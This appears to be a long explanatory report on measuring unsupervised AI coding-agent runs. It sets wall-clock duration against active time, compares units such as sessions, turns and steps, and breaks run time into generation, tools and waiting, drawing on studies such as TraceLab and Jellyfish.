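# Wall-clock duration and active work in measuring how long AI agents run unsupervised

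## What an unsupervised run is and what its length is used to show

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use software tools repeatedly to complete a task for a person. An unsupervised run is a stretch of that work in which no person steps in. Companies and researchers often describe agents by how long these runs last, and the figures range from under a minute to a week. Duration is appealing largely because it is easy to read off a log and needs no explanation. But people also use it to draw conclusions about trust, ability and output, and duration alone is not enough to support them.

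Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. The main ones keep a timestamped log of every session by default, and developers use them heavily enough for patterns to be visible. Agents that answer customers or place orders may behave quite differently.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple cycle at the centre of an agent, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as its example. The program combines the user's message, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt. It then converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that usually stand for a word or a piece of one. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the program turns these back into text. That text contains either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it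 is a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat through hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message without one. Control then returns to the user, whether the message is a report that the job is done or a question.

The model only produces text, and the harness does everything else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the harness as the software that provides the control loop, tool execution and turn management. The harness also records the timestamps, contains the rules for when to ask a person for permission, and can stop the loop. For example, the AI company Anthropic's kit for building agents lets a developer cap the number of rounds or the money spent. With neither cap, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools. The same model can therefore produce runs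 of very different lengths in two harnesses.

A small example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates the basic terms. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first requests a command that runs the tests, and three fail. It then requests the contents of two files. Next it edits one file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it reports the fix in a sentence and requests nothing further, and the loop ends.

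A tool call is one action the model asks software to take. The example has five: two test runs, two file reads and an edit. A step is one call to the model together with the tool calls it produces, and the example has four. Everything from the developer's message to the closing sentence is one turn. A turn can also end when the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. If the developer now asks for an extra test, a second turn begins in the same session, which is the continuous record of work with the agent. A session may contain many turns, with long gaps between them while the person is reading or away.

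The field has not settled on these words. The Anthropic page with the example calls each of the four steps a "turn", while Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent, uses the word for the whole stretch from the user's message to the end of the response. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) calls that stretch a request. So an agent that "ran for forty turns" could have worked for ten minutes with nobody present or for an afternoon in which a person typed forty messages.

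Zhu and colleagues also measured the size of turns in about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers, themselves included, who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. A turn averaged 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, but turns varied widely. Half had two tool calls or fewer, and about one in a hundred had 113 or more. These developers worked on research systems, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

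### Autonomy belongs to a deployment

Studies of agents in everyday use tend to treat a long run as a sign of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) informally defines autonomy as how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. At the low end, an agent does exactly what a person asked, while at the high end it decides for itself what to do and how, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic adds that autonomy emerges from a deployment and depends on the model's behaviour, how the user chooses to supervise it, and the product's design, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

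Claude Code's permission settings show that an agent can run with less supervision even when the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a manual mode, in which the agent asks before every file edit and shell command, and an auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. From version 2.1.283 onward, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode; earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans. Suppose a developer whose sessions used to start in manual mode installs the update and gives the same model the same job as the day before. The agent stopped five times for approval in the first run and doesn't stop at all in the second. If the first run's duration included the time spent waiting for approval, the second may well be shorter, even though the agent ran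 with more autonomy.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Autonomy can also be high in an agent whose only tool is a calculator, if it runs in the background all day and nobody checks its results. Such an agent could run for a year, so a long run does not by itself prove ability.

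*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses "autonomy" differently, to mean the limit of what an agent can do, measured by the complexity of the tasks it completes reliably without human help. That limit is worth measuring, but it is a different quantity, and the calculator agent would score near the bottom on it. Keeping "autonomy" for the deployment sense and giving the other quantity a plainer name, such as the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, would avoid much confusion.

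### Three questions behind one number

In January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, announced that a swarm of agents had run for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works". Writing in *Fortune*, Goldman (2026) presented the week as the latest point in a progression from models that stayed on task for seconds to ones that lasted minutes and then hours. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run of about 25 hours. Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* quotes an executive at the advertising group S4 Capital on coding agents that worked for 36 to 48 hours, "not making mistakes".

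A reader can take any of these durations as evidence of how much freedom people gave the agent, how hard a task it can do, or how much work it did. Each of these three things needs its own measurement.

Latitude covers what the agent may do without asking, how often someone intervenes, and who makes the meaningful decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures the last of these with a classifier, a model that lists the meaningful decisions in a session and attributes each to the user or the agent. Across roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A run's duration doesn't show who made either kind of decision. The 25-hour Codex run began only after an OpenAI employee had prepared a detailed specification and given the agent full access to an empty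 code repository. Staff at S4 Capital also write the requirements before a run starts. "Unsupervised" therefore describes only the hours of the run and leaves out the direction people gave beforehand.

A long gap between a user's messages is poor evidence that nobody was watching, because a person who watches the screen and sees no reason to interrupt leaves the same gap in the log as a person who is asleep. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent proceed without approvals more often than new users do, yet they interrupt it in around 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users might also just be attempting harder tasks.

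Running time does not show how hard a task an agent can do. Measuring that requires tasks of known difficulty and a record of which ones the agent completed. A slow agent may need hours for what a better one finishes in minutes, and an agent that keeps attempting failed repairs runs for a long time because it cannot do the task. Difficulty is commonly measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI sorts research assignments in this way, and estimates that between March and October 2026 the share of two-to-four-hour assignments that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46%. Those hours refer to human work, and the agents may have taken ten minutes or a whole night. The time horizons published by the research organisation METR also use human hours,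 so it is risky to compare them with a running time, as OpenAI does in its account of the 25-hour run. Better evidence of ability in that account is that the agent ran tests at each milestone and repaired what failed.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* objects that human time mixes the difficulty of a task with differences in skill among the people who do it. The objection is fair, but human time is at least meant to measure the task. The agent's own running time also depends on the speed of the model and of the user's computer.

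Measuring the amount of work requires a count of what the agent did or produced. OpenAI gives two such counts for its 25-hour run, about 13 million tokens and 30,000 lines of code. Both measure work more directly than the duration does, although 30,000 lines could be twice what the job needed. Duration is the least reliable measure of work when many agents run in parallel. Cursor later explained that its week-long browser project used a harness built to coordinate many thousands of agents. If a thousand of them had worked the entire week, the project would have used about nineteen years of agent time, but its reported duration would have been the same as for a single agent working for seven days.

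Some researchers acknowledge that they use duration as a stand-in for autonomy. The research newsletter jellyfishresearch, in *AI Agent Autonomy*, declines to define autonomy and sorts agents by turn duration and human involvement. Anthropic also measured turn duration, finding that the longest Claude Code turns had grown to over 45 minutes, but calls it "an imperfect proxy for autonomy". Better models finish the same work sooner, and helper agents working in parallel also shorten turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a rise in duration alone whether agents have been given more latitude or larger tasks.

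### Two runs of one hour

Two invented runs illustrate the problem. In the debugging run, a developer asks an agent to find out why a payment service loses one order in a thousand. The model reads code, guesses at the cause, adds logging, runs a short test, drops the guess and tries another. It does this for an hour and makes a hundred choices. In the build run, a developer asks an agent to rebuild a large project with a new version of the compiler. The model changes one line in a settings file and starts the build. The build finishes 58 minutes later, and the model writes a sentence saying it worked.

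Both runs have a wall-clock duration of one hour, which is the total time from the start of a run to its end. During the debugging run, the agent made a hundred choices that could each have gone wrong, and the developer corrected none of them. The build run involved perhaps two choices, and its length mostly reflects the size of the project. On a machine twice as fast, the build run would take about half an hour, though the agent would do the same work.

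The debugging run is realistic. In Anthropic's data, a user's message sets off around ten actions on average but sometimes more than a hundred, so the run is busier than most but still within ordinary use. The build run is realistic too, because a few slow commands can easily account for most of a long run. Zhu and colleagues found that tool calls longer than a minute made up only 4% of all calls but 85% of the total time spent on tools.

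Programmers have long made a similar distinction between a program's elapsed time and its processor time. A program that waits an hour for data from a network may use only a second of processor time, so its elapsed time is a poor measure of how much it computed. For agents, the nearest counterpart to processor time is active time, the part of the wall-clock duration in which the agent system is generating text or executing tools. If an agent works for ten minutes and then waits fifty for a developer to approve a command, its wall-clock duration is an hour and its active time is ten minutes.

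The analogy is imperfect because a tool is executing for fifty-eight minutes of the build run, so the computer is working while the model waits. On a plain reading of the definition, the build run therefore has a full hour of active time, just like the debugging run. Distinguishing the two runs requires either excluding the time the model spends waiting for tools or reporting its generating time separately. Counting tool waits and excluding them are both legitimate, but they give very different results for the same log, so a figure for active time means little unless whoever reports it states which waits it includes.

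Anyone who produces or judges a run length therefore has to make several decisions in order, because each one changes the numbers used in the next. The first is when the clock starts and stops. The next step is to split the elapsed time into generation, tool use and waiting, and to adjust for differences in speed between runs. Then one can choose between the median and the longest runs, and decide how to treat runs that someone cut off, that are still going, or that never entered the data. Counts of actions and decisions usually measure an agent's latitude or the amount of work better than minutes do. For difficulty, the useful number is an estimate of how long the work would take a person. Readers need to know these choices to tell what a claim such as "it ran for a week" supports.

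## Deciding when the clock starts and stops

An agent's log is a list of timestamped events, such as a user's message, a piece of model output, a tool call and its result. A run's duration is the time between two of those events, minus any excluded waits. The person measuring has to choose a unit, a start event and an end event, and decide whether to count the time the agent spends waiting for somebody. On the same logs, these choices can change the result by a factor of a hundred.

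### Session, turn or step

TraceLab, the University of Washington study of everyday coding work, shows how much the choice of unit matters. Zhu and colleagues wrote software that converts Claude Code and Codex logs to a common format, with one row per step, and removes the text of messages and tool results before release. The data cover about 357,000 steps and 23 models between September 2025 and June 2026. Of the 43 developers, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, including 16 who used both. The developers came from one research circle, which limits the session figures more than the others because a session's length depends heavily on whether people close it when they finish.

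In this data, the mean session lasts 8.2 hours, the mean turn 4.3 minutes, and the mean step about half a minute. Someone with these logs could truthfully report that agents run for eight hours or for four minutes, depending on whether they time sessions or turns.

Most of the gap between the two figures is time the agent spent waiting for the human's next message, which makes up 92.3% of all session time. Generation and tool use make up the rest. A few very long absences account for much of the waiting. The median session has a single turn and lasts about five minutes, with no waiting between turns, but 1% of sessions span more than 206 hours.

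Users also draw session boundaries in ways that have little to do with the work. In Claude Code, the command `/clear` starts a new session, so a developer who clears between jobs produces several short sessions, while one who doesn't produces a single long one. Resuming an old session normally keeps its identifier, so one session can include a week's holiday. jellyfishresearch defines a session both as one unique identifier and as one continuous run of the Claude Code program. These usually coincide, but clearing gives a new identifier to a program that is still running, and resuming carries an old identifier into a new run.

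Timing a step helps explain why an agent is slow, but a step is too short to show how long the agent kept going. The turn is the better unit for an unsupervised run because it normally begins when a person gives the agent a job and ends when the agent returns control.

### The events that start and end a turn

The natural time to start the clock is when the user sends a message. Starting at the model's first output would leave out any time spent in the provider's queue, which the user also had to wait through. Queue time is easy to subtract later if needed for a comparison.

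A turn can start without a person. Anthropic notes that a scheduled task in Claude Code starts at its set interval even while the session is idle, and that a message from another of the user's sessions can arrive as a new turn. Claude Code's usage export records a prompt whether the user or the program started the turn, so counting prompts overstates how often a person was present.

One of the long runs that jellyfishresearch examined came from an agent that ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output. If a job like that continues for a day, starting the clock at the last human message gives one 24-hour run, while starting it at each firing gives 144 very short ones. The 24-hour figure measures how long nobody stepped in, but it is almost useless as a measure of how long the agent worked. Analysts can avoid this problem by labelling machine-started turns and reporting them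 separately.

The end of a turn is harder to define when helper agents can keep working in the background after the main model writes its closing message. According to Anthropic, when a developer runs Claude Code by sending a single message and collecting a single result, the program holds that result until background helpers finish, up to a cap. The clock could reasonably stop either at the closing message or when the program returns the result. The later time is better for measuring an unsupervised run, because a helper that is still editing files can break something. Runs that crash or hit a limit have no natural end and need separate treatment.

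### Waiting for approval or an answer

When an agent waits for a person in the middle of a turn, the logs can count the wait as time spent running a tool. Suppose an agent needs to ask a developer which database to use. If it asks in an ordinary message, the turn ends and the developer's delay falls between turns. If it asks through a tool, the turn stays open and the delay is logged as the tool's running time.

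Claude Code has two tools that work this way. AskUserQuestion asks the user multiple-choice questions and, by default, waits until the user answers. ExitPlanMode, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, presents a plan for approval and leaves plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and proposes an approach before changing anything. The computer does almost nothing during an ExitPlanMode call, so the call lasts about as long as the person takes to notice the plan, read it and decide.

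The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, lists about 239 hours over 672 calls to ExitPlanMode, or about 21 minutes per call. The calls probably vary widely in length, since a small number of plans left overnight would be enough to produce that average. AskUserQuestion accounts for another 664 hours. Together the two tools logged about 900 hours, compared with roughly 1,250 for Claude Code's shell commands, the largest item on the list. The site uses later data than the paper, and its totals differ slightly, with a mean session of 7.5 hours and a mean turn of 3.7 minutes.

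TraceLab counts time as waiting for the human only when it falls between turns, and counts all time within a turn as generation or tool use. Its mean turn of 4.3 minutes must therefore include some time when the agent was waiting for an answer, and its 92.3% share for waiting on the human is, if anything, too low.

Ordinary permission prompts raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Codex logs usually give both the time from a tool call to its result and the time the tool itself ran. Zhu and colleagues found that the difference totaled 77.8 hours out of 418.1. For most calls it was a fraction of a second, but for one in a hundred it was ten seconds or more. They suspect that approvals explain the slow ones, although starting a shell or returning the output also takes time, and the logs don't separate these causes.

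An organisation that turns on Claude Code's optional tracing can separate waiting from work more cleanly. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that the trace records the wall-clock duration of each turn and, for each tool call, times the wait for a permission decision separately from the execution. An analyst can therefore subtract the permission waits from the turn. In auto mode, however, the permission wait can be a classifier's check with no person involved, so the analyst also needs the field that gives the source of the decision. AskUserQuestion requires no permission, so the wait for an answer presumably appears as execution and would remain after the subtraction.

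Companies that charge for agents by the hour have had to decide which time counts. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets a fee of $0.08 per session-hour for Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service, on top of the charge for tokens. Anthropic bills only for time when the session's status is "running", measured to the millisecond. Time spent waiting for the user's next message or for confirmation of a tool call is free. Alibaba Cloud similarly charges CNY 0.5 an hour for agent sessions on its Bailian platform while they are running and nothing while they are idle.

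These rules are a good model for defining active time, partly because customers who pay by the hour have a reason to check the definition. But running time presumably includes tool time, so the debugging run and the build run described earlier would incur the same hourly fee.

### Messages sent mid-run and closed laptops

Developers often type a message while the agent is still working. In TraceLab's logs, that message reaches the model with the next tool result and the loop continues, so Zhu and colleagues count the following step as started by a tool. jellyfishresearch instead treats human input as the boundary of a turn, so the same message splits one run into two. Its data don't show whether the user was interrupting the agent or just adding context.

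When a person sends a message while an agent is working, whether the clock should restart depends on what the analyst wants to measure. The agent worked straight through, so its working time should not restart. But a message such as "leave the old tests alone" is a human intervention, so it would be false to claim that the agent ran unsupervised for the whole period. An analyst can count the turn as a single run and also report the longest stretch without human input.

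A closed laptop is harder to spot because it usually leaves no event of its own in the log, only a delay before the next one. If the developer closes the lid between turns, the lost time looks like any other wait for a human. The longest such gap on the project site lasted about 31 days. Time lost during a command can look like work instead. TraceLab calculates Claude Code's tool times by subtracting the timestamp of the call from that of the result, so if a computer goes to sleep during a ten-second command and finishes it the next morning, the data could show a tool call that lasted all night.

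A common remedy is to cap long gaps. When Zhu and colleagues count no more than one hour of each wait for a human, the mean session falls from 8.2 hours to 1.8, and the human share of session time falls from 92.3% to 64.3%. The effect is so large because a few long gaps contain most of the waiting time. SyFI TraceLab finds that only 4 to 5% of waits last longer than an hour, but they account for about 90% of all waiting time.

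The researchers chose the one-hour limit because they study the cost of serving agents, and a provider keeps a session's processed text ready for reuse for roughly an hour. The limit has no special connection with human attention, and a 15-minute cap would give a lower share. Even with the one-hour cap, the total includes up to an hour of idle time for every long absence, so the capped session length still mostly measures when people came back.

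The start of a wait also needs a rule. TraceLab originally measured from the model's last output to the next message that triggered a response. This left out messages that triggered nothing and the time before a usage record that Codex writes after its output, so some idle time in Codex sessions ended up in an unexplained remainder. TraceLab now measures from the previous event of any kind to every user message. This captures the missing time, but if someone types during a long build, the minutes between the build's start and the message could count as waiting for a human even though the computer was busy.

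### What Jellyfish and Claude Code count as active

Jellyfish, the company behind jellyfishresearch, sells analytics about engineering teams. Its newsletter publishes exact definitions, which makes it possible to check what its numbers mean. A turn there is a stretch of minutes in which Claude Code was active, bounded by human interactions. "Active minutes" are the minutes in that turn with at least one sign of activity from the program. "Wall minutes" include idle gaps, and come from this formula, with the times in seconds:

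wall minutes = (turn end − turn start) / 60 + 1

The extra minute makes sense if the timestamps are precise only to the minute, because a turn that starts and ends in the same minute would otherwise have a length of zero. Claude Code exports its usage metrics every 60 seconds by default, which may be why Jellyfish works in whole minutes.

The formula can never give less than one minute, so the one-minute median session that jellyfishresearch reports is the lowest possible result. At least half of the sessions could have lasted five seconds or fifty-five without changing the median. This result is consistent with TraceLab's median turn of 38 seconds but can't confirm it. For long runs the extra minute hardly matters, since it turns 93 minutes into 94.

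The end of a Jellyfish turn is less clear. Jellyfish defines it as just before the next minute of human activity, and wall minutes include idle gaps. Under a literal reading, a turn would include the developer's lunch break whenever the agent finished before lunch. But the newsletter's longest durations are much too short to routinely include overnight gaps, so Jellyfish probably stops the clock at the last sign of activity.

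Claude Code exports an active-time metric, which Anthropic defines as time spent actively using the program, excluding idle time. The metric covers the user's activity as well as the agent's. Time labeled "user" covers interactions such as typing and reading responses, while time labeled "cli" covers tool execution and the model's responses. Only the "cli" time corresponds to the agent's active time, because the total also includes the minutes the user spent reading. It is unclear from the definition whether the clock runs while a permission prompt is unanswered, so that case is worth testing before relying on the metric.

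Even the "cli" figure and Jellyfish's active minutes can differ widely. If an agent works for three seconds in each of ten consecutive minutes, the "cli" figure is 30 seconds, while Jellyfish counts ten active minutes.

### One log and four durations

A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions can differ. At 9:00 a developer asks an agent to upgrade a payment library. The agent reads files and edits code for six minutes, then asks for permission to run the test suite. The developer has gone for coffee and approves the command at 9:16. The tests run for twelve minutes. At 9:20, during the tests, the developer types "don't touch the refund code", and the agent receives the message with the test results at 9:28. It makes more edits and reports at 9:34 that it has finished. The developer closes the laptop, returns at 13:34 and asks for a summary of the changes, which the agent delivers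 at 13:37.

| Definition | What the clock covers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock duration of the session | 9:00 to 13:37 | 4 hours 37 minutes |
| Wall-clock duration of the first turn | 9:00 to 9:34 | 34 minutes |
| Active time in the first turn | The same turn without the ten-minute wait for approval | 24 minutes |
| Longest stretch of work without human input | 9:20 to 9:34 | 14 minutes |

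All four figures are correct, and the longest is about twenty times the shortest. Only the 14-minute figure supports a claim that the agent worked without human intervention. The fairest figure for the time spent on the upgrade is 24 minutes, although the agent spent half of that waiting for tests. For the developer, the upgrade took 34 minutes, but it would have taken ten minutes less if they had stayed at the desk. The session figure is the hardest to justify because the laptop was shut for four of those hours, though it is the easiest to read off the log.

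## Splitting the elapsed time into generation, tools and waiting

Once an analyst has fixed the start and end of a turn, they can divide the elapsed time into generation, tool use and waiting. The debugging run and the build run both lasted an hour, and only this division distinguishes them. It also indicates how much time a faster computer, or a developer who stayed at the desk, would have saved in each run.

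### An identity for one turn

A turn consists of steps, and every step includes one call to the model. Ismayilov (2026), in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing*, models the length of such a call as the time to first token plus the number of output tokens divided by the model's speed. The time to first token is the delay before any output appears, during which the provider's machines process the prompt. Adding any time in the provider's queue gives the generation time of the step. The wall-clock duration of a whole turn, T, is then:

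T = Σ (q + f + o/s) + Σ t + h + w − v

The first sum runs over the steps. For each step, q is the queueing time, f the time to first token, o the number of output tokens (including any hidden reasoning) and s the speed in tokens per second. The second sum adds up the time, t, of every tool call. Harness overhead, h, covers jobs such as starting a shell or passing a result back to the model, and w is the time spent waiting for people. The overlap, v, removes time that the other terms count more than once.

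Overlap arises mostly when tools run in parallel. If the model requests three ten-minute test suites in a single step and the harness starts them together, all three finish ten minutes later. The log then contains 30 minutes of tool time for ten minutes of elapsed time, so v is 20 minutes. SyFI TraceLab therefore treats its tool-time totals as work attributed to tools, not as elapsed time. Ismayilov's model assumes that tool calls never overlap, which simplifies a simulation but is wrong for an agent that runs several searches at once.

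Tool time can also be estimated from the gaps between model calls. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing*, a guide to recording the requests that agents send to a model server, measures from the end of one model call to the arrival of the next. Parallel tools aren't double-counted, because the gap is elapsed time. Queueing doesn't distort the estimate either, because the server timestamps each request before it enters the queue. But the gap also includes harness overhead and, presumably, time spent waiting for approval.

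Few logs record harness overhead directly, so in practice an analyst sets h to whatever time remains after measuring everything else, which guarantees that the identity balances. A large h often means that the log has missed something, such as a laptop going to sleep. When the agent asks a person a question through a tool, the log records the wait as tool time, so it's easy to count the wait in both t and w when it belongs in only one.

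### An hour in five parts

Suppose an agent spends an hour fixing a bug, in 120 steps. In each step it waits 2 seconds for the first token and then produces 400 tokens at 50 tokens a second, which takes another 8 seconds. It runs the project's full test suite three times, at ten minutes a run. Reading, searching and editing files takes 2 minutes altogether. The agent asks once for permission to install a package, and the developer takes 8 minutes to respond. For simplicity, there is no queueing, harness overhead or overlap.

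| Part of the hour | Calculation | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 120 × 2 seconds | 4 | 7% |
| Producing output | 120 × 8 seconds | 16 | 27% |
| Test runs | 3 × 10 minutes | 30 | 50% |
| Short tool calls | | 2 | 3% |
| Waiting for approval | | 8 | 13% |
| Total | | 60 | 100% |

The hour contains 20 minutes of active time if only generation counts, and 52 minutes if all tool time counts too.

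We can also use the split to calculate how the duration would change in other circumstances. If the developer had approved the package at once, the run would have taken 52 minutes. If the machine had run the tests ten times as fast, it would have taken 33 minutes. The model could have produced the same 48,000 tokens and made the same edits in every case.

### What fills a turn in everyday coding

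Tools also take more time than generation in real turns, at least in TraceLab's record of everyday coding. Zhu and colleagues divided 2,783 hours of turn time and found that tools took 59.8% and generation 41.0%. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a tool can run while the model is still producing output.

On the project's website, which draws on a larger pool of data, SyFI TraceLab gives 61.0% for tools and 37.7% for generation. These add up to 98.7%, so some of the time belongs to neither. Most likely both datasets contain some overlap and some unexplained time, and the total shows only which of the two is larger. The overlap can't be very large in either dataset, because the average step has only 1.2 tool calls, which leaves few chances to run calls in parallel.

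These shares describe the total hours and are misleading about the typical turn, which is nearly all generation. Median generation time is 28.8 seconds per turn, and median tool time is 0.3 seconds. At the 99th percentile, generation time is 13.6 minutes and tool time is 34.4 minutes. Zhu and colleagues rank the two quantities separately, so these figures don't necessarily come from the same turns, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much. In long turns, tools take up most of the time. Claims about unsupervised agents usually concern long runs, so the durations they cite are probably mostly tool time.

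A small number of calls longer than a minute take up most of the tool time. Zhu and colleagues find that calls shorter than a second make up 61% of all calls but about 1% of that time. In Claude Code, a typical file read takes 27 milliseconds and a typical shell command takes a third of a second. Making all of these quick calls instantaneous would barely shorten long runs.

Some of what TraceLab counts as tool time is spent waiting for people, because Claude Code can ask questions and present plans through tools. The share of time attributed to tools therefore overstates how long software was running.

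TraceLab ends a turn at the model's last output, according to SyFI Trace Atlas, an earlier version of the project's site. If the agent asks a question through a tool and the user abandons the turn, the wait can add to tool time but not to turn time. Subtracting every such wait from turn time could therefore remove too much.

### Overhead and polling in Codex

Codex's logs usually record a tool's own running time separately from the longer wait for its result. The difference is 18.6% of the wait in the paper and 21.7% in the larger pool. SyFI TraceLab describes this difference as an upper bound on the time spent waiting around the call.

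Almost all of this difference comes from `exec_command`, the tool Codex uses to launch commands. Zhu and colleagues found that 64.1 of the 97.8 hours spent on these calls, about two-thirds, were not reported as execution. The difference across all Codex tools was still under 3% of total turn time. TraceLab uses the shorter duration whenever it has one, so its tool share leaves out most of this overhead, which belongs in h.

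A different tool, `write_stdin`, takes up far more time. It accounts for 314.6 of the 418.1 hours in the comparison, and nearly all of that is reported as execution. The tool can send text to a program that is already running, but agents often use it just to wait. Codex moves long commands into the background so that they don't block the agent. The model then checks a command repeatedly, which is called polling, by calling `write_stdin` with no text. The harness returns any new output from the command.

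Each poll has a time limit. pi.dev's *pi unified exec*, a third-party package that copies the two Codex tools, returns from `exec_command` within 30 seconds, even if the command is still running, and allows up to five minutes for a poll. *feat: add configurable write_stdin timeout*, a change in a copy of Codex's source code, also defaults to a five-minute maximum. A ten-minute test run could therefore appear in the log as one `exec_command` call followed by two or three polls. However, the average `write_stdin` call in TraceLab lasts only about 19 seconds. At that rate, the run would need over thirty polls, each with its own call to the model.

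This makes it hard to compare tool calls across harnesses. A ten-minute command can appear as a single ten-minute call in Claude Code's log but as several shorter calls in Codex's. That is probably part of why calls over a minute make up 92% of tool time in Claude Code but only 61% in Codex. Before comparing the two, an analyst should join each poll to the command it was checking.

Polling a running command also adds a little generation time to the wait. Zhu and colleagues found an unusually large number of Codex steps with only about 40 output tokens, which they attribute to `write_stdin`. In these steps, the model does little more than check whether the command has finished.

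### Why the shares differ between workloads

Other studies find different proportions. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code on software repair tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash on 111, for 144 runs. Each run had a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the software the task needed.

Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the time, tools took 13–24%, and the model took 40–45%. Most of the start-up time was spent adjusting user IDs across the files in the container image, which could be as large as 17 gigabytes. The start-up figures exclude downloading the image, so a run on a new machine would take longer to begin. A developer who already has the project open doesn't wait for any of this. If start-up takes 48% of a run, measuring from when the container starts instead of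 when the agent starts nearly doubles the duration.

Even with start-up time excluded, tools took an average of 19.8% of the time with Haiku and 34.9% with GLM, compared with 60% in TraceLab. The tasks were smaller than TraceLab's, and shell commands averaged 4 to 6 seconds. The TraceLab developers were building and evaluating research systems, where a single command can run for hours. They were also present to answer questions, and the time they took to reply counts as tool time.

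Tests took the largest share of shell time with both models, 73.3% for Haiku and 44.5% for GLM. Zheng and colleagues found that agents ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks. These repeats took up 7.4% of Haiku's execution time and 20.5% of GLM's, and in one GLM task, the agent ran the same test command 56 times in a row. Rerunning a test after each edit is good practice, but 56 consecutive runs more likely mean that the agent was stuck, so a high share of tool time doesn't guarantee careful work.

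The split between tool time and generation time can also depend on which agent's log the analyst reads. With Haiku, 17.3% of tool time went on calls that handed part of the job to another agent. The main agent's log records such a call as a running tool, but during the call a model is generating text and requesting tools of its own. To split this time correctly, the analyst also needs the other agent's log.

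Delays differ again for agents that search the web or query databases. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured tool time on three benchmarks as part of work on making agents faster. *Demystifying Delays in Reasoning* (Qi, Abhyankar and Zhang) reports a pilot study of research agents, which answer questions by searching the web. It measured only the searches.

| Study | Work | Share of time in tools |
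|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Everyday coding, within turns | 60% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Software repair, including start-up | 13–24% |
| Bai and colleagues | Database queries with simulated delays (tau2-bench) | 16% |
| Bai and colleagues | Questions answered with web search (GAIA) | 19% |
| Bai and colleagues | Web search and page browsing (BrowseComp) | 37% |
| Qi and colleagues | Research with an agent built by LangChain | 50% (web search only) |
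| Qi and colleagues | Research with GPT-5 | 73% (web search only) |

The tau2-bench figure depends partly on the experiment's design. The database is simulated, and the researchers set a minimum delay of two seconds per call. A five-second minimum would have raised the share for the same tasks. The BrowseComp figure depends heavily on a few slow pages, much as TraceLab's does on a few slow commands. Bai and colleagues report a median tool time of 1.19 seconds on BrowseComp, but one call in twenty takes 70 seconds or more.

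The tool share also depends on the model's speed. Bai and colleagues point out that as models get faster, agents spend a growing fraction of their time waiting for tools. In the 60-minute example, doubling the output speed from 50 to 100 tokens a second would cut generation by 8 minutes and raise the tool share from 53% to 62%, even though the tests would take just as long. A model that reasons at length before each search has a lower tool share than one that searches immediately, because it spends more time generating.

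Overlapping tool calls with generation can shorten a run without removing any of the work. Bai and colleagues' system, SPORK, predicts the next tool call while the model is still reasoning and starts it early. If the model then makes that call, the result is already available or on its way. If not, the system discards the result and runs the correct call as usual. On GAIA, this reduced the median time per question from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds, with accuracy within one percentage point of the original. The agent did slightly more computing in that shorter time, since some predictions were wrong.

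All these shares are averages, and individual runs vary a great deal. With start-up excluded, the share for tools ranged from 0% to 86% across the tasks that Zheng and colleagues ran. When they gave an agent the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and reached a different solution each time. An average share from another study is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the run itself, particularly if the kind of work differs.

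### Whether waiting for a test counts as work

The treatment of waiting matters most for the longest runs. jellyfishresearch looked at a small sample from the longest 0.1% of runs in its data. One lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests each change to a project. Another was the scheduled check described earlier, which produced nothing. Without knowing the sample's size, we cannot tell how common such runs are, but they show that a run can be among the longest in the data even when the agent does very little.

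Jellyfish also examined 341 of the longest sessions in which agents built new features, leaving out those that behaved like scheduled jobs. Work on user interfaces and data pipelines ran long mainly because of waits for browser tests and data-processing jobs. Work on login and access control had the lowest proportion of idle time. Jellyfish inferred these reasons from the text that accompanied the code changes, which is weaker evidence than timestamps because a developer may mention a slow test suite that wasn't the main cause of a long run. Still, the explanation fits TraceLab's finding that a few slow commands account for most tool time.

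There is a good case for counting the time an agent spends waiting for a test as work, although the answer isn't obvious. The agent chose which test to run and will use the result to decide what to do next. Testing is also part of doing the job properly. If waiting for tests didn't count at all, an agent that skipped them would appear to have done as much work as one that tested every change.

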